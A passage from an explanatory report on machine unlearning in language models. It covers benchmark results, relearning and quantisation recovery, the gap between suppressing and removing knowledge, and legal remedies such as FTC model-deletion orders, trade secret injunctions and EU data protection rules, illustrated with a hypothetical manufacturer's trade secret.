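| Subtracting weight changes | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

The retrained model gave the result a court would want. It lost what only the removed document had taught and kept almost everything else. None of the nine unlearning methods came close to that result. Gradient ascent removed the most, but the model also lost about half of the shared facts. The last method in the table fine-tunes the model on the removed document, measures how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original model. The resulting model still scored 35.3 on the removed document's content.

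Most of the methods stopped the model from reciting the document's wording. That might satisfy a songwriter, but not the manufacturer, who needs the information itself removed. Scores for general ability barely changed, so a supplier that ran only standard tests would not notice how much related knowledge it had destroyed.

These figures depend on the stopping rule. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data in which its score for the other documents' facts fell below 70, so the experiment guaranteed some damage. Stopping earlier would have preserved more of those facts but removed less of the targeted knowledge. The comparison between methods is fair, but it does not show the best each could do.

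Unlearning in a real product could be harder than in DUSK, because a failure threshold is mixed up with the physics of pumps, whereas a professor's office number is a separate fact. It could be easier if the secret passages were marked first, so that the forget set contained no shared facts, but the manufacturer would have to do the marking.

### How forgotten answers come back

A model that lacked the forgotten facts could not recover them from training on something else. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, tested this on models that had unlearned two of TOFU's fictional authors. In one test they trained the models further on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to those authors, and in another they trained them on a tenth of the forgotten answers and asked about the rest. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 92 on the forgotten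 questions before unlearning. The two right-hand columns show the worst result across several training settings.

| Method | Right after unlearning | After ordinary instructions | After a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 20.0 | 21.6 | 44.8 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 20.9 | 89.1 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

RMU looked best right after unlearning, but it had hidden nearly all the knowledge rather than removed it. After training on a few answers about an author, the model could give other details about that author. Those answers couldn't have taught it the other details, so they must still have been in the weights. NPO's unlearning held up, but when it was used on facts about real people, which the models had learned in their original training, it lowered scores on knowledge they should have kept from 81 to 55. A smaller model that had unlearned those facts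 by gradient ascent with a retain set got none of them right at first, but 33% after further training on ordinary instructions. The manufacturer's records would be more like those facts if the supplier had trained them into its base model.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated why harmless training brings back unlearned facts. They had models forget ten authors from TOFU, including their full names. They then trained the models either on other facts about those authors or on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same sentence pattern. Training on the same sentence pattern restored the forgotten names far more than training on the same authors did, and after one unlearning method it restored them completely. In an older test on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless filler text brought back about as much as training on passages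 about the books.

This is a problem for customers of a supplier that serves a single industry, because maintenance logs from different factories tend to follow similar templates. The supplier's next routine update on other customers' logs could be the kind of training that revives the manufacturer's. Yoon and colleagues found that rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning reduced the problem. Their main experiments used fairly small models and invented authors, so they do not show how strong the effect would be in a commercial product.

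Compression can undo unlearning without any training. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation. If a group of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits allow 16 values, spaced about 0.013 apart. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.001, then about 92% of the time it rounds to the same value as the original weight. With eight bits the spacing is 0.0008, and most such changes survive. This matches the results in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), where four-bit compression weakened forgetting the most and eight-bit compression had little effect. Unlearning by gradient ascent survived even four-bit compression, but only because it had changed the weights so much that it also wrecked the model.

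Newer methods resist compression better, though unevenly. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that four-bit compression raised its method's score for remembered facts from about 19 to 29 on MUSE's news articles but lowered it slightly on the books. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) made forgetting survive compression much better by changing only the layers that matter most to the forgotten material.

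Results differ for isolated personal details. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on 400 invented people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers, then applying five unlearning methods to some of the details. Compressing the model alone brought back little of the removed information. But an auditor with full access to the weights could still recover much of what the methods had supposedly removed. After one method, the auditor could recover up to 97% of the postcodes, although the model gave nonsense when asked directly. Customers of a hosted product do not have that access, but the supplier does, and so does anyone who steals the weights or downloads a published model.

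Some recovery tests overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning, because any model gets better at a subject when it trains on related material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) corrects for this by giving the same further training to a reference model that never saw the forget set. The leak is then $a_u - a_r$, where $a_u$ and $a_r$ are the unlearned and reference models' scores on the forgotten questions after that training. Li and colleagues did not report such a reference for their tests, but a jump like RMU's is too large for ordinary learning to explain.

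### Unlearning in a model that keeps learning

A supplier whose product changes only once a year could unlearn a customer's data, test the result and release it. A continually learning product keeps training after the test, and each update could bring back some of what was unlearned. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes to about 1,750 updates a year.

An obvious defence against relearning is to make the weights hard to change, but this also makes it harder for the model to learn customers' new tasks. Li and colleagues show that a developer could easily mistake this general effect for success at blocking the forgotten facts. In one experiment, they let a model relearn those facts, then trained it to suppress them again while behaving on everything else as it had before the relearning. This defence cut recovery of the facts by nearly half. But when they then taught the model to classify news articles,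 it reached 78.9% accuracy, against 82.0% for the undefended model, because the defence had also trained it to resist ordinary learning.

Their fix changes what the defended model is compared with. They record the weight changes that relearning causes, apply them to both the defended model and an undefended copy, and then train the defended model to match the copy on everything except the forgotten facts. The effects of relearning that both models share cancel out, so the training penalises only what the defence added. The model's accuracy on the news task rose to 85.2%, and recovery after retraining on a tenth of the answers stayed low, at 25 instead of 45. When the same defence was combined with RMU, recovery still reached 52, down from 88.

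Li and colleagues note that their defence inherits any weaknesses of the original unlearning method, and that each unlearned model needs its own rehearsals. They followed one model through 891 steps of training on a single new task, so their results don't show how it would fare after a year of updates from thousands of customers.

The supplier also has to consider information outside the weights. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted fake secrets in an assistant's chat histories. After deleting the original messages, the researchers could still recover about a fifth of the secrets from the assistant's summaries of those messages. After they deleted the summaries too, they could recover none. *K-Bench* adds that the common benchmarks check only a model's direct answers, so they would miss a secret that appears in an agent's reasoning or in an instruction it sends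 to another program.

### Removing, suppressing and complying

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals and often assume that either will satisfy the law. Removal takes particular data out of the training and therefore out of the weights. Suppression makes a model or the software around it less likely to output something, and either goal can be achieved without the other.

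Filtering a phone number out of a model's output leaves the number in the weights. A model retrained without the number may still produce it, because it has learned the format from other numbers. The paper's best example is an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs showing the character. A user can also supply missing information in the prompt.

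Whether either result meets a legal duty depends on the duty. In 2019 the EU's top court ruled on a person's request that Google stop showing certain links. It required Google to keep the links out of search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The Munich court in the GEMA case, however, banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models as well as in its answers, so a filter alone would not have been enough.

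For the manufacturer, the important difference is between disclosing a secret and using it. Suppose the supplier adds a filter that stops the assistant from stating the vibration threshold. Rival factories can no longer read the figure, but the assistant still warns them at the right moment because the figure is still in its weights. The supplier is therefore still selling the benefit of the secret. The filter might satisfy a duty not to disclose the secret, but it would not satisfy a duty not to use it.

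Suppression also requires the supplier to have a record of the secret it is blocking, so a customer that asks for its knowledge to be forgotten may have to let the supplier keep a list of that knowledge.

### When blocking the answer may be enough

There is still a good case for suppression. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that the useful goal is often to quickly stop a model from giving out flagged information without harming anything else, rather than to erase that information. Its method leaves the weights alone, takes in each new request with almost no delay, and kept nearly all of the model's other knowledge after a long series of requests. None of the weight-changing methods that Jeung and colleagues tested preserved neighbouring knowledge as well. A supplier could also log attempts to get at the blocked material and regularly test the filter with new wording.

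Bogen and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that in some areas of law, reasonable efforts may be enough even if the results are imperfect, and that judges might consider whether the developer took sensible steps to fix the problem. They also think many people who ask for unlearning care mainly about the model's outputs.

The argument for filtering is strongest when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the duty concerns disclosure, and one leak would do limited harm. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month that touch on the blocked material and the filter misses one in a thousand, ten answers a month get through. Leaking a song lyric would do the songwriter very little harm, but the first leak of the manufacturer's threshold could reach a competitor who writes it down. Filters also do nothing for a model with published weights, because anyone who downloads it can run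 it without them.

### What a certificate could truthfully say

A departing customer will probably ask the supplier to confirm in writing that its model has forgotten the customer's data. The supplier's honest answer depends on what it did to remove that data.

| What the supplier did | What it could certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted notes or an adapter | It deleted the listed files, their copies and any summaries, and the base model's fingerprint is unchanged | That it never trained another model on the records |
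| Retrained the model, or one shard, without the records | The new weights come from a run whose data manifest leaves out the listed files | That the model cannot give the same warning, since other factories' data may teach it |
| Used an approximate method | On a stated date, a particular version scored no higher than stated levels on stated tests | That the information is gone, or that it will stay hidden after changes nobody tested |
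| Added a filter | The filter blocked a stated share of test questions | That the model no longer holds or uses the information |

Retraining gives the manufacturer what trade secret law would. If the retrained model still predicts the failure because other customers' logs contain the same pattern, the supplier could fairly say it learned the pattern from those logs.

Approximate methods support much weaker claims. Xu and colleagues write that passing a set of tests supports a claim only for the conditions and times tested, and that a certificate needs a proof whose assumptions cover the actual model and data. None of the language model experiments described here provides such a proof. A test report should at least cover questions asked in several forms, the compressed version of the model that customers use, and the kind of further training the supplier plans to do. It should also report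 damage to related knowledge, because a model that has become useless can still pass a forgetting test.

A supplier that could afford to retrain its model without the records would release that model, so the report needs something else to compare the scores with. Planted markers can provide a comparison. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) already tests unlearning with artificial traces planted in individual training examples. The manufacturer could use the invented pumps from its contract checks, each with a fault code picked at random from a thousand. If it planted 20 of them in the records it gave the supplier, a model that had never seen the records would rank the right code among its top hundred guesses for about two of the pumps. Such a model would have about a 1 in 400 chance of doing this for seven or more, so a count that high would indicate that the unlearning had failed. The manufacturer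 should not say which pumps are invented until after the test, or the supplier could remove only those. A good result would show that the model had lost the codes, but not that it had lost the other patterns it learned from the same logs.

Any certificate for an approximate unlearning method should also name the version of the weights it covers and expire when they change. A supplier that updates its model every five hours would have to rerun the tests before each release or promise the customer something it has not checked.

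## Orders to delete a model

The manufacturer may not trust a certificate from its old supplier, because approximate unlearning often leaves the knowledge recoverable. It could instead ask a judge or regulator to make the supplier destroy the model. Since 2019, American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, under names such as model deletion and algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained.

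### The regulator's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The agency accused the company of collecting Facebook users' personal information through an app while telling them that it took nothing that could identify them. The company had used the data to train algorithms that targeted advertisements. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required it to destroy the data and any work product derived even partly from it, including "algorithms or equations". The company had until ten days after the order took effect, about ten weeks after receiving it. It also had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and never benefit from the data again.

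Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the order. It was unclear what the order could achieve, because the company had closed in 2018 shortly after filing for bankruptcy, as The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* points out.

Everalbum, the next target, was still in business. It ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that it misled users about their control over this and kept photos after people had deactivated their accounts. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had 30 days to destroy those photos. It had 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, along with the lists of numbers it had calculated from the faces of users who had not consented.

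Everalbum had to swear to each step under penalty of perjury and report on its compliance after a year. The FTC could demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer, but Everalbum identified which models it had trained on the photos. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the agency promised to publish the one-year report, but even a complete report would still have been the company's own account.

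Both orders let the company keep anything that a court or another law required it to preserve. The manufacturer would need the same exception, because its best evidence is the supplier's checkpoints and training logs. It should ask the court to have the model preserved from the start of the case and to order any destruction only at the end.

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, traces how the wording spread. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a nearly identical clause in March 2022, after the FTC accused it of illegally collecting children's data through its weight-loss app, Kurbo. In February 2024, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete customers' photos and videos, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, after its face recognition system wrongly identified customers as criminals. The public learns little about compliance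 with such orders, because companies send their confirmations to the FTC.

The FTC did not always require companies to delete their models. In 2023 it excused the camera maker Ring from destroying models where this was "technically infeasible". The same year it let Amazon keep models already trained on children's voice recordings, and only prohibited the company from using recordings to build or improve models once it had to delete those recordings.

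The agency used the remedy again in January 2025 against companies that sell location data. In its order against one of them, Mobilewalla, the FTC defined a "Data Product" to include any model or algorithm developed with the company's historic location data. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* confirms that the data brokers had to delete such products.

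Later settlements have been milder. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against General Motors, from January 2026, gives the carmaker 180 days to destroy driver data it had already collected, unless the drivers consent. The deletion clause does not mention models, and it lets General Motors keep data it needs for research and product development. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that a $10 million settlement with Disney and a March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said that people saw deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

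The OkCupid case still ended with a company deleting models. In 2014 OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, which trained face recognition models on them. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. By then it could have benefited from the photos for up to twelve years.

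### When a small share of the data condemns the model

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of the case for deletion. A model outlasts its training data, so an order to delete only the data leaves the developer with most of what it wanted. Fines are hard to set at the right level, and a company may pay and continue. A regulator that orders deletion does not need to calculate how much the company gained.

His objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data, however little, condemns the whole model. He illustrates this with Shakespeare, supposing for the sake of argument that training on the plays had been illegal. The complete works contain 884,647 words, and 75 words make about 100 tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's share is

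$$\frac{884{,}647 \times 100/75}{13 \times 10^{12}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 0.000009%. Most of what people pay GPT-4 to do, such as writing software or translating, would hardly suffer without it.

The name "disgorgement" does little to justify this rule. Ordinary disgorgement takes the profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must provide evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Wilf-Townsend thinks the early orders can be defended on this basis, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum probably got most of their models' value from the disputed data. The argument fails for a large general model whose training data includes a few unlawful documents.

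The rule would also distort settlements. Suppose the old supplier's model is worth $50 million, the manufacturer's records added $1 million of that, and the manufacturer has a 20% chance of winning. A claim for that gain is worth 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. But if losing means destroying the model, the supplier's expected loss is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, and it might pay nearly that much to settle.

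This calculation assumes that the supplier could not replace the model. If $V$ is the model's value, $v$ the part that came from the records, and $C$ the cost of retraining, including sales lost in the meantime, then deletion costs the supplier about

$$\min(V,\; C + v)$$

With $C$ at $3 million, that is $4 million, and the pressure to settle falls from $10 million to $800,000. For a supplier that fine-tuned a published model, $C$ might be quite small, so a deletion order would be little more than an order to repeat one training run. For a company that trained its own base model, $C$ could be hundreds of millions of dollars. A court therefore needs to know the cost of retraining as well as the value of the model.

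Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. Otherwise, they should consider how blameworthy the developer was, what harm the model will go on causing, who else depends on it, and whether a narrower order would work. He describes an order to delete a model as a permanent injunction, for which an American plaintiff usually has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy.

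He compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts normally order the builder to remove the intrusion, but they usually let it stand in return for payment if it is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. The old supplier meets the first two conditions if it used the records in a large shared model. It can hardly meet the third, because it knew whose records they were. Its best defence would be a contract that let it use customers' data to "improve" its products, which might show that it honestly believed it had permission.

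A private plaintiff that wins a deletion order can also accept payment not to enforce it. The manufacturer and the supplier could make such a deal if the model is worth more to the supplier than its destruction is to the manufacturer. A regulator can't comfortably do the same, because it would be accepting money to let a company go on benefiting from a violation. Wilf-Townsend therefore asks regulators to take extra care before ordering the destruction of something useful.

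If the supplier had published the weights, an order would not apply to copies that other people had downloaded, because an American court order generally binds only the parties to the case.

### Removing less than the whole model

*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the technical alternatives. The four researchers all worked for Amazon's cloud business, which has an obvious interest in avoiding deletion. They use "model disgorgement" for any way of reducing or eliminating the effect of improperly used data while damaging the model as little as possible. The table lists their five methods and what each would mean for the manufacturer.

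| Method | When the developer must act | Guarantee that the data has no effect | The manufacturer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | After the complaint | Certain | The supplier trains again without them |
| Selective forgetting, or unlearning | After the complaint | Probable at best | The supplier adjusts the finished weights |
| Compartmentalisation | Before training | Certain | The supplier deletes the separate weights that learned from them |
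| Differential privacy | During training | Probable | Noise hides any single log entry, but not a pattern found in hundreds |
| Dataset emulation | Before training | Certain for the original files | The supplier trains on imitation data, which may contain the same failure pattern |

A supplier that made no preparations can use only the first two methods. Retraining is exact but expensive, and it can disrupt customers. Achille and colleagues note that even retraining the same model on the same data can change its behaviour enough to disrupt systems that rely on it. The supplier's other factories may have planned their maintenance around the model's warnings, and a new model might issue warnings at different times.

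Unlearning involves a trade-off between computation and model quality. Many methods estimate how the disputed data changed the weights and reverse that change. Estimates that take less computation contain more error, so the developer adds more random noise to mask the error, and the noise makes the model less accurate.

Achille and colleagues also warn about the Streisand effect, where trying to hide something draws attention to it. A properly retrained model would treat the manufacturer's pump much as it treats similar pumps. If the supplier instead forced its model to perform badly on that pump, a competitor might notice that the model's predictions were unusually uncertain within one narrow range of vibration, which would point towards the secret.

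A court could also order a rollback to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on the records. This requires the least retraining if the records were used late in training. If the supplier updates its model weekly, used the manufacturer's records in update 30 and has now reached update 56, it would have to repeat 27 updates without the records but could keep the first 29.

If a model learns from its users, the supplier would have to discard the feedback on that pump as well as the records from those 27 updates. Once the model had learned the manufacturer's threshold, technicians at other factories were accepting or rejecting suggestions that depended on it. Training on their reactions would help teach the model the threshold again.

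### Vague requests and pirated files

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the scope of the ban was unclear. The publishers had sued over 500 songs, but their proposed ban also covered the rest of their catalogues, which contained hundreds of thousands of works and kept changing, so Anthropic could not have known exactly which lyrics to leave out. Lee also found that the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair.

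The manufacturer would face both objections. A request that the supplier stop using "everything it learned" at the factory would fail for the same reason as the publishers' request, and for the reason the judges in *SI Handling* objected to a ban on "concepting" conveyors. A request limited to one list of files and one set of thresholds would be more likely to succeed. The manufacturer also has a stronger argument about harm, because damages can't restore a secret once competitors know it.

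The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over the use of their books, requires Anthropic to destroy pirated book files and the copies made from them, but not its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement that September.

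The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model, whereas an order in the FTC's usual words would have covered every model trained even partly on those files. The settlement's narrower scope fits Alsup's ruling that Anthropic broke the law by acquiring and keeping the pirated copies, not by training. The manufacturer, by contrast, gave the supplier the records willingly and objects to the training, so returning the files would leave most of the wrong uncorrected. Unlike the settlement, the Munich court's ban in the song lyrics case covered the models themselves.

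### Taking back a head start

Trade secret law gives judges more flexibility. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal judge can forbid use of a secret and order active steps to protect it. In exceptional circumstances that would make a ban unfair, the judge can instead let the use continue for a reasonable royalty, for no longer than a ban would have lasted. Dinneen and Vagle expected such a royalty if a supplier had trained a secret into shared weights.

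Under article 12 of the 2016 Directive, European judges can order the destruction of all or part of an electronic file "containing or embodying" a trade secret. A weights file from which an expert can recover the manufacturer's threshold arguably embodies that secret. Article 13 requires the judge to consider the value of the secret, the supplier's conduct, and the interests of other people and the public, which covers much of the balancing that Wilf-Townsend wants. A court can also order the supplier to remove the infringing quality from infringing goods, which for a model could mean retraining.

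Courts can also transfer what someone made from a secret. In 2025 a court in Massachusetts ordered patents reassigned in a trade secret case. A patent is a separate asset with a defined subject, so a court can transfer it without taking anything else. Weights are harder to transfer. Even a copy tuned only on the manufacturer's records, which comes closest to being a separate asset, still contains the supplier's base model. If the supplier tuned one copy on data from the manufacturer and nine other customers, handing it to the manufacturer could expose the other customers' secrets.

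Many injunctions are meant only to cancel the wrongdoer's head start. The "lead time" injunction that the judges preferred in *SI Handling* lasts as long as honest development would have taken. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act likewise lets courts continue an injunction after a secret has become public, for long enough to remove the advantage.

For a model, honest development mostly means collecting similar data lawfully. Suppose the manufacturer's records describe 60 failures of the pump, and the supplier's other customers, who have agreed to training, report 15 a year. The supplier would have needed

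$$\frac{60}{15} = 4\ \text{years}$$

to learn the pattern honestly. If it has already sold the warnings for 18 months, a court could ban them for the remaining two and a half years and award damages for the 18 months. Experts would argue about the estimate, since a rival might need fewer failures if it already understood the physics, or might have found the pattern by testing pumps in a laboratory.

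This remedy suits model weights better than deletion because the supplier does not have to find the secret in the model and remove it. The supplier only has to stop selling the benefit of the secret until it could have discovered the secret itself. A permanent ban would give the manufacturer more protection than trade secret law provides, since competitors are free to discover the pattern on their own.

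The ban would still need some supervision. If the supplier kept improving the old model while it waited, nobody could tell whether its warnings came from the manufacturer's records or from the newly collected failure data. A judge could require the supplier to train a separate model on the lawful data and release that one when the ban expired.

### Personal data in the weights

European privacy regulators can order deletion too, but only to protect people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 after the Irish regulator asked how the law applies to AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that data, or obtain it through ordinary questions, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to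 decide this case by case.

Under that standard, testing a model only with plain questions is inadequate. The experiments in which fine-tuning brought back memorised books show that an assistant may withhold text that its weights still contain, and a company's fine-tuning service gives customers a realistic way to extract it.

The Board says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order the deletion of the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If deleting only that part is not possible, the regulator can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator may take into account that the developer can correct the problem by retraining. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica contained no proportionality test.

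The Board also took a position close to the opposite of the "no bad bytes" rule. If a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes it truly anonymous, European data protection law no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

Neither outcome would help the manufacturer much, because the supplier could satisfy a privacy regulator by removing the technicians' names and still keep the vibration threshold.

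### What a court could order against the old supplier

The manufacturer's prospects depend on where the supplier stored what it learned from the records and how precisely the manufacturer can describe that knowledge. The table covers cases where the manufacturer has proved that its threshold was secret and that the supplier had no permission to train on the records.

| Order requested | Prospects | Main reason |
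|---|---|---|
| Destroy the records, cleaned copies and any notes | Very good | It costs the supplier little |
| Delete an adapter or copy tuned only on the records | Good | Nearly everything it added to the base model came from them |
| Stop selling warnings based on the threshold for a fixed time | Good, unless safety is at stake | The judge can define the ban and an expert can test it |
| Retrain a copy shared by ten customers without the records | Fair | The cost may be one fine-tuning run, but nine customers face disruption |
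| Pay a royalty for continued use | Fair | It is the likely alternative where a ban would harm others |
| Transfer the shared model to the manufacturer | Very poor | It contains other people's data and work |
| Delete the general base model | Very poor | The loss would far exceed what the records contributed |

The ban on warnings is the most useful of these against a supplier that used shared weights. Software outside the model could enforce it by blocking the alarm for that pump. This would deprive rivals of the warning itself, which a filter on the assistant's statements would not do. An expert could check compliance by feeding the product invented machine histories, the same test the manufacturer could use to prove use in the first place.

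The judge would have to leave the supplier free to give warnings that anyone could give. If the pump maker's handbook recommends stopping the machine at a certain vibration reading, the product should still be able to give that warning. The order could forbid only alarms that come before the handbook's limits are reached. It should also let the supplier offer earlier warnings once the supplier has trained a clean model on lawful data, even before the ban is due to expire.

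A court could refuse to order deletion on safety grounds. Suppose a failing pump can injure someone, and other factories now depend on the model's three weeks' notice. A judge who weighs the public interest would be reluctant to switch the warning off, and would probably make the supplier pay a royalty instead. The manufacturer's competitors would go on using its secret, and the manufacturer would have to make sure that the royalty reflected its lost advantage as well as the supplier's profits.
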